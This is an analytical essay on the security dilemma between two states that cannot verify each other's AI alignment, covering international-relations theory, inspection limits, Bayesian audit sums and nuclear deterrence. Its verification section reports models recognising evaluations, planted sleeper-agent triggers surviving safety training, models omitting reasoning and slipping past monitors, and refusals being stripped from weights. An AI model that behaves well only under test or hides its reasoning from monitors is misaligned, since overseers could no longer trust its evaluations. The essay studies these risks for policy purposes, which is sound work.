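# The security dilemma between states that cannot verify each other's AI alignment

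## The security dilemma and what it means for an AI to be aligned

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so both can end up worse off even though neither wants to attack. Scholars of international relations worked out the idea around 1950, with armies and atomic bombs in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to the competition to build systems that match or far exceed human abilities. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the mere possibility that the first state to build such a system would take over the world could set off "an intense security dilemma and arms race". Most of this literature is about the United States and China, but the logic is easier to follow with two invented states.

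Two states, A and B, have each built a powerful AI that is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers or operators intend. Each government correctly believes that its own system is safe, but neither can check the other's. A's leaders can see that B has large data centres and a capable AI, and they can listen to B's assurances, but they cannot tell whether B's system is aligned or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Both states are also security-seeking, in that each wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe, but neither can be sure that this is true of the other.

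### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from a condition he thought as old as history, in which groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers power to escape theirs. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep gathering power in what Herz called a "vicious circle". His argument doesn't assume an aggressor, only groups that can hurt one another and have no authority to appeal to.

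The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea in the same years. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture printed in 1950, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing long afterwards often find two parties, each half right, caught in a "terrible predicament". A year later he argued that the core of this predicament was a failure of imagination. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Butterfield held that leaders know their own motives are peaceful but cannot enter into the other side's "counter-fear" or grasp how those motives could look threatening from outside. In the base case this gap is wide, because A's leaders can rely on their own engineers' test results while B's leaders have only A's word.

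Herz and Butterfield disagreed about whether adversaries can escape the security dilemma. Nicholas Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* that Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, but Herz thought each adversary could come to recognise the other's hostile-looking conduct as a defensive response to its own.

The security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis defines it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is that many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make others less secure. Within a country, a person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Between states, protection often threatens others. How often depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Jervis's example is the British navy.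 Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large threatened every state with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis agrees that the German navy was directed against Britain, but thinks the British overlooked something the Germans knew well, that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could hold German colonies and trade hostage, whatever Britain intended.

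Booth and Wheeler divide the predicament into two decisions. Leaders have to interpret what the other side is doing, then choose between deterring and reassuring it. If they misread defence as aggression and arm in response, they create hostility that neither side intended, but misplaced trust leaves them open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler reserve the term "security dilemma" for these two hard choices and call the spiral that may follow a "security paradox". Most other writers use "security dilemma" for the whole sequence.

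### Why it is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a conflict of aims

Two states can race each other for quite different reasons, and from outside the races look much the same.

Jervis illustrates the incentives with a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a meal he likes less and the others get nothing. Each hunter will therefore stay if he trusts the others to stay, and leave if he thinks another is about to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, in which each side prefers to race only if it expects the other to race. A's best outcome is that both states hold back, followed by racing while B holds back, then both racing, and last, holding back while B races.

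Jervis distinguishes the security dilemma from the stag hunt. The stag hunt describes what the parties want, while the security dilemma is a further difficulty that Rousseau's hunters do not face. A hunter can sharpen his spear without alarming the others, but when a state strengthens itself in case its rival races, it gives the rival a reason to think that the race has begun.

A prisoner's dilemma has the same ranking of outcomes as an assurance game, but with the top two swapped. Each side would most like to race while the other holds back, and racing is its best choice whatever the other does. If the game is played only once, both race, although both would be better off if both held back. The difference between the games matters most for what proof of restraint can achieve. If A receives perfect evidence that B has stopped building, A also stops in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's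 dilemma it continues because racing while B holds back is the outcome it most wants. Inspections can therefore end a race in an assurance game, but on their own they are nearly useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis notes that when the same parties expect to meet indefinitely, the game can be analysed much like a stag hunt, since each would give up the power to cheat if the other did. It is doubtful how far this applies to powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which requires future opportunities to do so. A state that won completely would leave its rivals few such opportunities.

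Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They give three reasons why a state should prefer mutual restraint: a race could provoke a great-power war, the builders could lose control of their AI, and even a controlled AI could concentrate domestic power in very few hands. In the base case, A trusts its own AI, so A's leaders do not count losing control of it as a reason to hold back, though they may still worry about B losing control of B's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats a "trust game" as only one of four possible strategic worlds, whose extent depends on how much the winner stands to gain and how uncertain the technology is. In another of these worlds, the frontrunner would prefer to pause, but the laggard still sees a benefit in racing to catch up.

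The claim that A and B both like mutual restraint best is therefore a contestable assumption. It is made to isolate the effect of doubt, because if A and B race anyway, greed cannot be the explanation.

Greed explains a plain conflict of aims. If B wants to dominate A, A's distrust is accurate, and better information would only confirm it. Booth and Wheeler say that once leaders have concluded that another state is a definite threat, they face a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) distinguishes a security dilemma by whether both sides prefer the status quo to the costs and risks of expansion. Charles Glaser, summarizing Jervis's argument in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes states with "fundamentally compatible goals" that still end up in competition and at war.

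Conduct alone rarely shows which case a state is in, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Jervis suggests asking whether much of the conflict would have gone away if each side had been able to read the other's archives at the time, a test that only historians can run. The base case is constructed so that the answer is yes for A and B, but their leaders cannot read each other's archives and so cannot know that they are in it.

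### Aligned with whom?

"Aligned" has two senses. In the narrow sense, used in the base case, an AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or operators intend. In the broader sense, it is aligned if its conduct is good for everyone. An AI can be aligned in the first sense but not the second. Suppose A's admirals ask their AI to find B's missile submarines, and it finds them quickly and accurately, with no hidden purpose of its own. The AI has worked as intended, but B's government faces a national emergency.

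Katzke and Futerman make a parallel point about domestic politics. A superintelligence under full control would give its controllers a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup, for example, far more likely to succeed. They argue that to keep such a system compatible with liberal democracy, its builders would need it to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This requirement is closer to the broad sense of alignment, and an engineering team could satisfy every narrow requirement without meeting it.

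The base case requires only narrow alignment. A's AI does what A's government intends, and A's government intends no attack, so A doesn't attack. The AI doesn't have to give any weight to the people of B. Broad alignment would be a much easier case, because an AI that refused to help anyone conquer B would itself protect B. If A could prove to B that its AI was like that, the two states would have little left to argue about. If A could prove only narrow alignment, B's leaders would know that the AI obeys A, but they still wouldn't know what A will ask it to do.

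B's leaders are thus uncertain whether the AI will obey the government and what the government wants. Game theorists combine such hidden facts into a player's *type*, which here means whether a state and its AI would threaten others.

### Verification, decisive advantage and two kinds of first strike

Verification means establishing a claim about a rival's AI with evidence that the rival could not easily have faked. A's published safety report is not such evidence, because a government with a dangerous system could publish the same report. Katzke and Futerman propose a regime to verify that states are keeping an agreement not to pursue superintelligence at all. But A and B already have their systems, so each would need to establish how the other's system behaves and will go on behaving. As long as they cannot do that, whichever of them is ahead holds an *opaque lead*, an advantage in AI that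 others know about or suspect, though they cannot inspect the systems behind it.

An opaque lead is alarming mainly because it might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest use the term in nearly this sense and are unsure that anyone could achieve it. The leading state would have to reduce the harm it expected from a retaliatory attack to a level short of disaster, which would be very hard against a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman use the narrower term "decisive military advantage" and attach two conditions. The AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual rise, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

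Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that a mistaken belief in such an advantage can do much of the damage of a real one. Stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology and expect from it, so the fear that a rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike could prompt preventive action even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

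A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a state makes a preemptive attack because it thinks a rival is about to attack. If B bombs A's data centres in March because the model that A will finish in the autumn would put B at A's mercy, the attack is preventive, and B's leaders may believe that A has no plans against them. If B bombs the same buildings because its intelligence service reports that A will strike tonight, the attack is preemptive. Writers on AI use these terms inconsistently. Katzke and Futerman, for instance, call a strike on an unfinished superintelligence project "preemptive", though by the usual distinction it is preventive.

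### The puzzle

Nothing in the base case seems dangerous. A's AI does what A intends, and B's does what B intends. Neither government wants a war, and both would rather hold back together than race. Someone who could look into both capitals and both sets of data centres would find no threat, but neither state can inspect the other this way.

B's leaders cannot see that A's system is safe, so they act on the chance that it isn't. A good enough inspection would remove that uncertainty, but Jervis's work gives reason to think that some of their fear would remain. He wrote in 2001 that even states certain of one another's good intentions today cannot neglect the possibility of aggression later, and in 1978 that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors". He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but something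 besides mistrust, such as a dangerous growth in the other's relative power, prevents that bargain.

A weaker state might fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. An AI that faithfully carries out its government's intentions is no obstacle to trampling and could be an excellent tool for it. How much inspection could reassure B therefore depends on how much B fears A's AI itself, rather than what A's government might do with it.

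## Why one state cannot check another state's AI

Suppose A wants to reassure B and agrees to let B's experts inspect its AI program. They might want to know how many advanced AI chips A owns, what A has trained on them, which of the resulting models A has deployed, whether those models are aligned, and whether their successors will be. These questions get harder to answer as the list goes on. Inspectors could verify a lot about the chips but much less about alignment, which is what B is worried about.

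### Chips, training runs and deployed models

Chips are physical objects. A large data centre needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity, so B has a fair chance of finding it from satellite pictures. Inspectors inside could count the chips and compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. The weak point is undeclared chips. If A bought chips through front companies and spread them over small sites, inspectors could count every chip in the declared data centres correctly and still have the wrong total.

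To check what A has trained, B would need to know what A's chips have been used for. A could hand over the log of a training run and copies of the model saved at various stages. Inspectors could then rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training and see whether they get the same saved copies. They would need A's code and data, or a machine that both states trusted to make the comparison without revealing them. Even an accurate log would not show whether A had done another run on chips that B doesn't know about.

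A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file can compute a short digital fingerprint of it, which will almost certainly change if even one number does. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of the model they examined and later confirm that a data centre is running the same file. But this check only works on machines the inspectors can reach, and A can copy the file, alter the copy and run it somewhere else.

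Two long reports from 2025 deal mainly with claims of this sort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI work. These rely on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build some of this technology or test it against a determined cheat. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are also fairly hopeful, and think states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technical advances.

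If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, or releasing a model before certain tests, inspectors have an event to look for. Alignment is harder to inspect because it is a claim about how a system would behave in situations that mostly haven't happened yet.

### Why alignment is harder to check

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, explains why engineers cannot work out what a modern AI will do by tracing the rules in its code, as they can with ordinary software. Developers train a neural network rather than write it, and its behaviour depends on up to trillions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program. Even if B's inspectors had A's entire model, they would still have to learn about it largely by testing it.

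Tests cover few situations. CNAS describes an AI agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in a series of obstacle courses where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent reached it every time, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and nothing in its training had distinguished this from getting the coin. Inspectors who used only the original courses would have passed it. For A's AI, the equivalent of moving the coin might be a war, or a chance to disable B's defences unnoticed, and inspectors would find it hard to stage either convincingly.

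Convincing staging matters because models often recognise tests. In some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, according to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. In a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). These numbers aren't evidence of deception, since a model can notice a test and behave just as well outside it. But they make a pass weaker evidence of alignment, because the model may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

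Someone can also hide a loyalty in a model on purpose. Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared and then did something harmful. CNAS reports that these models passed standard safety evaluations and that the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that hidden triggers arise by accident. B still has reason to worry, because A's government could plant one too.

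The problem gets worse as A's engineers get better at alignment in the narrow sense of making an AI do what A wants. Such an AI will behave peacefully in front of B's inspectors if A wants it to, and differently next month if A wants that. Its conduct during the visit is therefore mainly evidence of what A wanted the inspectors to see. The inspectors also couldn't simply fail every AI that is capable of deceit. CNAS points out that national security work requires systems that withhold information, deceive and use force when someone with authority orders it. A's military AI has to be able to deceive A's enemies, of which B is the most likely.

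A also decides what the inspectors see. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's assessment of risks from its own models, the company gave the nonprofit evaluator METR three kinds of nonpublic evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR could reasonably assume that Anthropic wasn't forging documents or coaching its staff to lie. B's inspectors could not assume this about a rival government, and they would also have to consider that A might have undisclosed copies of the model.

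Strict inspections might even make matters worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this writing sometimes reveals an intention to cheat. If B's inspectors fail every model that writes such things, A has a reason to train its model to stop writing them, which is easier than training it to stop cheating. CNAS warns the American government about the same effect in government purchasing.

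All this concerns one model at one point in time. A could retrain the model the week after the inspectors leave, and will replace it before long anyway. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk of losing control of AI, even over months. Improving a model can also make a previously harmless fault dangerous. CNAS writes that if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, more capability may only make it better at finding them.

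A's government may change too, as Jervis warned. Patell and Guest add that how a government behaves while others can still constrain it may be a poor guide to how it would behave with overwhelming power, a difficulty they call the power shift. B therefore has to assess A's future AI and A's future government together, and it cannot inspect either today.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

AISI tests leading models before their release with the developers' cooperation, so its findings show what evaluators can learn when developers help them. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report on how oversight might erode, which drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. Test results followed in December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which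 found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Written reasoning is an important part of that evidence, but models now need it less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve problems of about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when asked, though they struggled to do this over very long texts. They were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

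AISI explicitly asked models for the omissions it tested, and it has no figures on how often models make them in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that newer models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If so, A's engineers could make their system safer while B's evidence of its safety got weaker.

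The terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators also indicate how much a cooperative host will reveal. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. It wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees went to work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto what they publish but can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

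Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. In November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is a different subject from alignment but a good example of privileged access. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it might help other developers go faster. Readers who trust METR may accept its conclusions, but a rival government would have to rely on foreign experts without seeing most of their best evidence, which the company had removed to keep it from competitors.

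OpenAI's terms are stricter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and some of OpenAI's safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies their devices, decides whether they may see anything more, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

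Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, again within agreed limits. Both groups may tell the public what limits they worked under, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers felt the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

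The comparison with rival states is loose. These companies gave access voluntarily, and a treaty could require a government to give more. But the companies wanted outsiders to believe them, and none of the assessors worked for an enemy. Governments have further reasons to refuse inspectors, including the fear that inspectors will pass on what they learn to the people who choose bombing targets. The restriction on internal-only models would also limit access to the systems a rival most wants to inspect, because B worries about A's strongest system, whether or not A has released it.

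### How much an audit can change B's mind

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows what a weak inspection is worth. B starts with a 20% doubt, meaning that it sees a 20% chance that A's AI is deceptive (misaligned, but able to look aligned). A lets B's experts carry out an audit that an aligned AI passes 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. A's AI passes. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, B's new doubt is the share of all passes that would come from deceptive systems:

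(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.18 / 0.972 ≈ 18.5%

B has learned very little, because a deceptive AI would nearly always have passed as well. Now suppose that a deceptive AI would pass only 10% of the time:

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.02 / 0.812 ≈ 2.5%

Aligned systems pass equally often in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from catching deceptive ones. Even an excellent audit result for A's AI may therefore barely reassure B if B thinks a dangerous AI would have done just as well.

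Repeating the weak audit would probably do very little to reduce B's doubt, because an AI that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next. About two dozen passes in a row would bring that doubt down to the same 2.5% only if each audit gave a deceptive AI an independent 10% chance of slipping up.

The weak audit can raise B's doubt much more than it can lower it. If A's AI failed, B's doubt would rise from 20% to about 71%, even though two in every seven failures would come from aligned systems. A pass would lower B's doubt by only about 1.5 points. A's AI is unlikely to fail if it is aligned, but A's leaders may still hesitate to allow the audit.

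In practice, B wouldn't know which audit it had. Measuring how often deceptive AIs pass requires AIs known to be deceptive, and the ones researchers build for this purpose may be easier to catch than real ones. If B thinks the pass rate for deceptive systems is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, its doubt after a pass is about 11%.

Hidden AI systems restore some of the doubt that an audit removes. Suppose B knows it has the better audit, which has lowered its estimate of the chance that A's audited model is deceptive from 20% to 2.5%. B also sees a one in four chance that A is secretly running a second, separately trained system, which would still have a 20% chance of being deceptive. The chance that A has at least one deceptive AI is then about 7%, nearly three times the figure for the audited model alone.

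### What the owner can know

One objection to the base case is that if B's experts can't establish that A's AI is aligned, A's own engineers may not be able to either. Both groups face the same trillions of numbers and run much the same tests.

The objection is strong at present, because the science in 2026 does not support a government's claim to be certain about its AI. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

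But knowing something is different from being able to prove it to an enemy. A's engineers don't have to worry that A has faked its own records. They know which copies exist, watched the training, and can read months of records from internal use. They can also experiment on the network itself, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. CNAS argues that for high-stakes decisions it is important to understand what happened during training as well as to test the outputs, and the training is much easier for the owner to understand than for a visitor.

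The audit figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose A's engineers also began by putting the chance that their AI was deceptive at 20%. They know how they ran their tests and kept their records, and they judge that a deceptive AI would have had only a 10% chance of passing. Their estimate falls to 2.5%. B receives the same records but has to allow for the possibility that A altered them to look better, so it judges that a deceptive AI would have produced records this good 90% of the time. B reasons just as correctly as A, but its estimate falls only to 18.5%.

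Even private evidence can be hard to interpret. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, together with much other nonpublic material, and agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR differed from Anthropic in thinking it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That dispute was about automated research, but evaluators could easily disagree about alignment evidence too. Even good private evidence should therefore leave A's leaders with a small doubt.

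A might instead be confident without strong evidence and happen to be right. Its engineers might run the usual tests and get good results, and a government in a hurry might then declare the system safe. If the system is aligned, A's belief is true, but largely by luck, because the tests would probably have looked fine even if the system were misaligned. Such haste is plausible. CNAS quotes an American defence strategy from January 2026 which holds that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. So A's reliance on its AI gives B little reason to think that A has strong evidence for trusting it.

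The base case requires only that A's belief be correct, so A may have private evidence for it or may merely be confident. These possibilities call for different remedies. If A has private evidence, the difficulty is conveying it to B, and better inspection technology could help. If A is merely confident, it has no evidence to convey. Given full access, B would discover that A had been guessing and might be more worried than before.

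For a state that is merely confident its AI is aligned, research would do more good than inspection. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states publish their alignment methods, training procedures and evaluations, keep their other capabilities private, and accept mutual inspection of the kind used for nuclear materials. It notes that some alignment methods also make a system more capable, so the two can't be fully separated. Publication wouldn't prove that A had used the published method on the model it runs. But if the method was good, A would have better reasons for its confidence, and B might start with less than 20% doubt before any inspection.

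## Why an aligned AI can still threaten a rival

Even if A proved that its AI was aligned, B's leaders would not know what A would ask it to do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a rival's powerful AI endangers a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race, has the same two bad outcomes for the state that comes second. If the winner's AI is aligned with the winner, the winner dominates the loser in every field and leaves it with almost nothing, and if alignment fails, both states suffer the full disaster.

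The case for fearing an aligned AI can be set out in steps:

1. If A gets far enough ahead in AI, it may gain the power to dominate B.
2. An aligned AI does what its owners want, so A's AI would help A dominate B if A wanted that.
3. B cannot know what A's owners want, or what they will want once they have that power.
4. Therefore, proof that A's AI is aligned would remove B's fear of an accident but leave its fear of domination.

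The conclusion follows, but we can't tell from it how much fear would remain, because the "may" in the first premise could mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty. B's leaders would react very differently to those two extremes.

### Could A dominate B?

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), believers in a decisive strategic advantage expect new weapons of mass destruction, defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that might completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic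 monopoly", it would no longer have to fear those weapons, perhaps because its AI could locate every enemy submarine and mobile launcher.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is unlikely. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that advanced AI, even superintelligence, will probably not undo the nuclear revolution. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he holds that nuclear weapons were revolutionary less for the size of their explosions than because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. No defence can reliably stop such an attack, and striking first cannot reliably prevent it if the other side has made its weapons hard enough to find and destroy.

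Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the Kim family has not given them up even though the United States has thousands more warheads. So even if AI made A enormously rich, A could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed B.

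Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. If A threatened B's survival, B would have strong reason to accept a high risk of nuclear war.

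To escape this, A's AI would have to enable either a first strike that disarmed B or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy B's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. In an invented example, if B had 200 launchers and A had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, A's chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could estimate the odds reliably, because no realistic test could supply the data.

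B could also make A's task harder, even without an equally good AI. It could build decoys and isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, B could hide them in large lakes. To get past a better missile defence, B could use hypersonic missiles that change course at random, or it could smuggle nuclear weapons in instead of using missiles. Drug traffickers get huge quantities past border controls, and Fearon sees no reason why small nuclear devices couldn't travel the same way.

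Fearon asks what even a superintelligence could not do, in answer to believers who might say it would overcome all these obstacles. He argues that useful discussion becomes impossible if AI may have any power that physics allows. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. A brilliant weapon design also has to pass through factories, training and arguments between departments before it becomes a working force, which gives the other side time to respond.

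Fearon concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, though he considers it fanciful. He also concedes that AI could help a state conquer an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, or take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not regard as vital, and that protecting nuclear forces from AI could be expensive and dangerous. He has no considered view on AI systems that threaten the world on their own.

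Much therefore depends on whether B has nuclear weapons, which the base case does not specify. Without them, B can take little reassurance from Fearon's argument. Even with them, B still has to keep them safe, which may take longer than A needs to find a weakness. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up weapons research, countermeasures that took that long could come too late.

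Fearon also doubts that trying to define superintelligence is worthwhile, since by hypothesis we cannot now conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Their reply is a good reason not to put the chance of domination at zero, but it doesn't show that the chance is high.

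Subnuclear dominance is harder for Fearon's argument to rule out. If A could shut down B's power grid at will, B's missiles would still deter an invasion, but B could hardly threaten nuclear war over every trade dispute. A might then get its way on many issues that don't put B's survival at stake. Fearon's argument seems stronger than his opponents' on the conquest of a well-armed nuclear state, because they have not explained how A could become confident enough to try it.

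### What B's leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right, B's leaders may not believe him, and stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology, as Mueller points out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this point to nuclear forces in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think the mere impression that an enemy could locate a state's missiles and submarines might be enough to undermine deterrence.

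A first strike is difficult to test, so A cannot be sure that one would work and has good reason not to try it. The same uncertainty gives B some reason to keep worrying, because it cannot rule out that a strike would succeed.

A's technology firms might also frighten B with claims meant for shareholders. Mueller, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell what its AI could do in war. But he notes that governments have little influence over how AI's military potential is described compared with companies, which have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

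Policymakers can also underestimate the threat. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less afraid of a rival's lead but also slower to notice a real danger.

### Could A build an AI that refuses?

The second premise is nearly true by definition. But A's present leaders might intend their AI to disobey their successors. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. If the training worked well enough, A's AI would refuse to help trample B even if a later government ordered it to. Patell and Guest call an arrangement that makes A unable to trample B a "foreclosure guarantee".

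Engineers today cannot guarantee that an AI system will refuse forbidden requests, and users keep finding ways to get forbidden answers. Inspecting this safeguard would be no easier than inspecting alignment, especially since anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals it learned in training.

Even an AI that reliably refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that A's engineers turned into weapons. AI systems also help to build their successors, so each one would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same safeguard. Patell and Guest point out that this requirement could make it harder for developers to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong. It could also lock in bad principles as permanently as good ones.

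A weaker version might still help a little. If A published the rule and could change it only through a public process, breaking it would cause A some delay and embarrassment. But for now, B has to assume that A's AI will obey A.

Private companies build the leading American AI systems, so it may be unclear who the AI's owners are. Rivals may not care much about the distinction between companies and the state. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments could believe the two have close ties even where few exist.

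### What A wants now and what it will want later

Because of the power shift that Patell and Guest describe, B can learn little from A's past conduct about how A would use overwhelming power. If A has kept the peace for 50 years, that is evidence of goodwill only to the extent that a domineering A would have acted differently. A domineering A that feared B's missiles would probably have kept the peace too.

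The sum works in the same way as for an audit that deceptive AIs nearly always pass. Suppose B begins with a 50% chance that A would dominate it if it could. A restrained A would certainly have kept the peace, and a domineering but frightened A would have done so 95% of the time. After 50 peaceful years, B's estimate is

(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 1.00) = 0.475 / 0.975 ≈ 49%

Half a century of good behaviour has moved it by about one percentage point.

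The power shift also makes A's promises less credible. A could deposit a large sum abroad that it would lose if it broke its word, but if AI made A many times richer, that loss might be too small to deter it.

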